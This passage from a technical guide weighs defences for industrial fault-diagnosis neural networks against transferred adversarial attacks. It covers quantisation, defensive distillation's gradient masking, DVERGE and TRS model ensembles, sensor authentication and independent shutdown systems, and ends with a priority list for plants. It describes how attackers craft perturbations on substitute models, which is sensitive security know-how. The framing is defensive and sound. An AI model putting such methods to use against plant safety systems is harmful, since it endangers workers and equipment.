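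Quantisation rounds each reading to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. One might expect this to erase any disturbance much smaller than the gap between levels, but it doesn't do so on average. Let the gap be $\Delta$ and the disturbance $\delta$, with $|\delta| < \Delta$. If a reading is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding thresholds, the disturbance pushes it over one with probability $|\delta|/\Delta$, and the rounded value then jumps by a full $\Delta$:

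$$\text{average change} = \frac{|\delta|}{\Delta} \times \Delta = |\delta|$$

With a gap of 0.25 between rounding levels and a disturbance of 0.03, 88% of readings don't change and 12% jump by 0.25. Across the 1,664 numbers that the TCN reads, many small changes that favour the attack can still add up. This may be why rounding to 32 levels helped so little against FGSM at larger disturbances. Rounding worked much better against DeepFool, which left the quantised TCN at 0.81 or higher, probably because DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary and a little rounding can move the input back across it.

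Coarser rounding also discards information the model needs. The TCN's clean accuracy was 0.90 with 256 levels, 0.82 with 32 and 0.76 with 4.

The defensive autoencoder rebuilds each input before diagnosis, which removes some of the disturbance but also some useful detail. Gradient regularisation penalises the network during training if a tiny step along its gradient changes the output. It protected well against attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.03 but gave little protection at 0.15.

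*DFDAN* (2024) proposes a method for cleaning vibration signals. A separate neural network checks whether someone has altered the signal, then tries to restore it using what it has learned about the signal's frequencies. The diagnosis model doesn't change, which would suit a plant that can't retrain its supplier's model. The check may be more useful to a plant than the repair, since a warning of tampering gives staff a reason to inspect the machine and the computer network.

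### Why hiding the gradient doesn't stop a transferred attack

In defensive distillation, a developer trains a second network to reproduce the class probabilities of the first. Both networks calculate these from their internal scores $z_i$, softened by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Pozdnyakov and colleagues set $T$ to 100 during training. At that setting, the second network needs a gap of 300 between its two top scores to produce the same probabilities as a gap of 3 at $T = 1$. When the developer sets $T$ back to 1 for normal use, the probability of the wrong class falls to about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss also becomes zero, so FGSM leaves the signal unchanged.

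But the decision boundary is still close to the signal, so an attacker can calculate a direction on a source model whose gradient hasn't vanished, and the perturbation will still cross the target's boundary. The distilled TCN kept an accuracy of at least 0.87 against white-box FGSM at every budget, but its accuracy fell to between 0.26 and 0.52 against transferred FGSM. The unprotected TCN did better than that at every budget.

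A transferred attack that does more damage than a direct one suggests that a defence is hiding gradients. The combined defence may be doing this in the MLP, which at a budget of 0.15 was 84% accurate under white-box FGSM but only 54% accurate under the transferred attack. The GRU and TCN stayed above 70%, so the combined defence may work less well when the source and target have similar designs.

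White-box PGD also reduced all three networks with the combined defence to below 0.5 at that budget. The benchmark's only transferred attack uses FGSM, which was also used to train the defence, and a transferred PGD attack might do more damage. The defence is worth trying because its drawbacks are small, but an engineer should test it with several attacks before relying on it.

### When the attacker uses the same defence

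In the benchmark, the attacker's MLP was not adversarially trained. A better-informed attacker could defend their source model too, which made attacks transfer better in image studies such as *Defense That Attacks*. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that a deliberately simple attack transferred between defences of the same kind, including purifiers, which clean an image before classification. The researchers argue that training models for the same kind of robustness can strengthen each one but leave them with the same weaknesses.

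*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports results that seem to conflict with those of *Defense That Attacks*. The researchers ranked 68 defended image classifiers by their resistance to direct attack, then used one from each tenth of the ranking to attack the others with nine methods. A source model's resistance did not reliably predict how well its attacks transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. However, with only ten source models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to stand out from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also compared defended models with one another, while *Defense That Attacks* compared them with ordinary models.

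An engineer who adversarially trains a plant's model should therefore attack it from both ordinary and adversarially trained sources.

### Training models to have different weaknesses

A plant could also run several models and try to prevent one attack from fooling them all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained groups of image classifiers for this purpose. They slightly alter an image of a dog, for example, until one model's internal features match those of a cat. The other models then learn to label the altered image "dog", which requires them to avoid relying on the features that misled the first model. Each model takes a turn as the one misled, so the models gradually come to depend on different fragile features.

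With three small networks of the same design, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another. With ADP, an earlier method, 60% to 70% transferred. With GAL, which pushes the models' gradients apart, more than 80% still transferred between two of the three networks.

Attacks from outside the group were more successful. The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight networks, with attack budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tried 30 attacks on each image and counted a failure if any worked.

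| Training method | Clean images | Ordinary sources, 0.03 | Ordinary sources, 0.07 | Sources with the same defence, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 63.9% | Not reported |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 57.9% | Not reported |

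DVERGE keeps most of the clean accuracy and gives useful protection against small disturbances. But each network in a DVERGE group still has weaknesses, and an attacker's source model may share some of them with several networks at once. Low transfer between a plant's own models therefore doesn't show that attacks from an outside model will fail against the group. Attackers who knew the defence and trained their own DVERGE group roughly halved the accuracy that remained.

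The benefit can vary within a group. In one group of five networks trained with a larger disturbance, 79% of the attacks that fooled the second network also fooled the fourth. Training three networks with DVERGE took 10.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1 hour for ordinary training and 11.5 hours for adversarial training. The plant also has to run every network in the group on every signal.

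*TRS* (2021) explains why separating gradients, as GAL does, isn't enough. Suppose two models' gradients are perpendicular at the original signal. An attack that follows the first has no first-order effect on the second, but the second model's gradient can turn as the signal moves. If that gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a disturbance of overall size $\varepsilon$ raises the second model's loss by no more than

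$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\,\varepsilon^2$$

This limit is useful only if $\beta$ is small, which means that the model is smooth. TRS therefore penalises large gradients anywhere near the training data, as well as training the models to have perpendicular gradients. This is consistent with the finding that smooth source models make better attacks. Smoothness makes the gradient at the starting point a reliable guide to how the model behaves nearby, so whether an attack transfers depends more closely on whether the models' gradients agree.

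Experiments on CIFAR-10 support the argument. Under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.01, a group trained only for perpendicular gradients had 0.0% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE and 50.5% for TRS. Against transferred attacks with a budget of 0.06, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other method fell below 6%. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.4, TRS kept more than 85% and DVERGE kept 20.2%.

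Making models' gradients perpendicular does not fully protect a group of models. A disturbance halfway between two perpendicular gradients still has 71% ($1/\sqrt{2}$) of the greatest first-order effect on each model, and with three models the figure is 58%. An attacker with a good source model for each member of the group could therefore attack all of them together, so each member also needs to be insensitive to disturbances on its own.

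### Is it enough to choose different architectures?

Choosing different network designs takes much less computation than DVERGE or TRS, but it doesn't reliably reduce transfer. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the transferred attacks all came from an MLP. At a budget of 0.03, they left the unprotected MLP, GRU and TCN with accuracies of 0.54, 0.53 and 0.52, so having a different design from the source gave the GRU and TCN no advantage. However, the attacker trained a substitute on each target's own outputs, which may have made the source and target more alike than independently trained models.

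Transfer between bearing models ranged from almost total to almost none, and the hyperdimensional model was tested only against attacks built on a very different network. A plant that already owns two designs can test whether attacks transfer between them. A plant buying a second model would probably do better with one that reads a different physical quantity than with another network that reads the same signal.

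*Deep Fusion* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a group defence specifically for industrial systems. The defence combines the predictions of several models with those of "erosion models", which the paper's attack also uses to compensate for a lack of diversity among the source models. The paper's main figure, 87.4%, is the average success rate of its targeted attack and doesn't measure the defence. If a plant's extra models are only slightly altered copies of one network, they may share most of its weaknesses.

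### Safeguards that can break the attack's path

All the defences so far assume that the altered signal reaches the model. Authentication can stop it from getting there. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each block of readings, and the server recalculates the code before it accepts the block. If someone changes a reading on the way, the codes no longer match. For a block of 2,048 two-byte readings, a 32-byte code adds less than 1% to the data. Each block also needs a counter or time stamp, because otherwise an intruder could replay an old block with its valid code.

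Authentication stops changes of any size between the sensor and the server, whatever model the attacker used. But if the embedded device in the bearing scenario held the key, an intruder who controlled it could give the altered signal a valid authentication code. The key therefore needs to be in the sensor itself or in protected hardware next to it, which may mean replacing old sensors. Even then, someone can loosen the sensor or vibrate the machine, which changes the signal before the code is calculated.

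An independent sensor lets a separate shutdown system act even if a transferred attack has fooled the diagnosis model. The shutdown system's wiring and logic must also be out of the intruder's reach. The extra hardware costs money and can cause needless shutdowns.

A conventional alarm is useful even when it has to read the same signal, because an engineer can calculate how much an attacker could achieve. Suppose it sounds when the root mean square level of the vibration exceeds a threshold. If the attacker can change each reading by at most $\varepsilon$, then

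$$\text{level}(x+\delta) \ge \text{level}(x) - \varepsilon$$

If an attack can change the signal by at most 0.1 in the same units, it cannot lower a level of 0.3 below 0.2. An alarm set just below 0.2 would therefore sound under any such attack, whether it was built using a source model or the target itself. But the lower threshold will cause more false alarms, and a simple level alarm may miss early faults that a diagnosis model would detect. The guarantee no longer holds if the intruder can replace the whole signal.

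### Safeguards that only lower the chance of success

Physical-balance checks, such as comparing a tank's level with its flows, catch crude disturbances but can miss slow changes or a replay of all the related readings. A check is much stronger if at least one reading comes from a sensor the attacker can't access.

Limiting access to plant data makes it harder to build a good source model. Building the Tennessee Eastman substitute, for example, required the target's inputs and outputs. The earlier experiments conflict on how much secrecy helps. Hiding the detector's details hindered attackers on the liquid-mixing testbed, but limiting their data did little to protect the simulated engines or the water systems.

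Restrictions also make it harder for outside specialists to maintain the system. Leaked recordings may remain useful to an attacker for years, because a plant can't easily change how its machines vibrate.

### An order of priority for a plant with limited means

The order below puts first the measures that also protect against replays and other attacks that need no source model.

1. Keep an independent shutdown system on every machine whose failure could injure someone, with a sensor that an intruder on the monitoring network can't reach. This is engineering judgement, supported by the fault-tree arithmetic.
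2. Restrict who can write to the devices between the sensors and the model, and authenticate readings at the sensor when equipment is due for replacement. This is also engineering judgement.
3. Restrict access to labelled recordings, live outputs and model details. Experiments support this in part, but their results conflict.
4. Compare related sensors with one another and over time. Experiments on water-system data support this, while applying it to other processes is a matter of judgement.
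5. Try FGSM training with 256-level quantisation, and test it with transferred PGD as well as FGSM. The evidence is one experiment on a simulated plant, where the TCN lost about one point of clean accuracy.
6. Use PGD adversarial training over many budgets if the plant can accept more everyday errors. The same experiment shows both its broad protection and its 13-point cost for the TCN.
7. Consider DVERGE or TRS only if the plant already needs several models. The evidence comes from image experiments, so the engineer would have to repeat the transfer tests on the plant's own signals.

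Defensive distillation doesn't belong on the list, because the benchmark's transferred attack did more damage to the distilled TCN than to the unprotected one.
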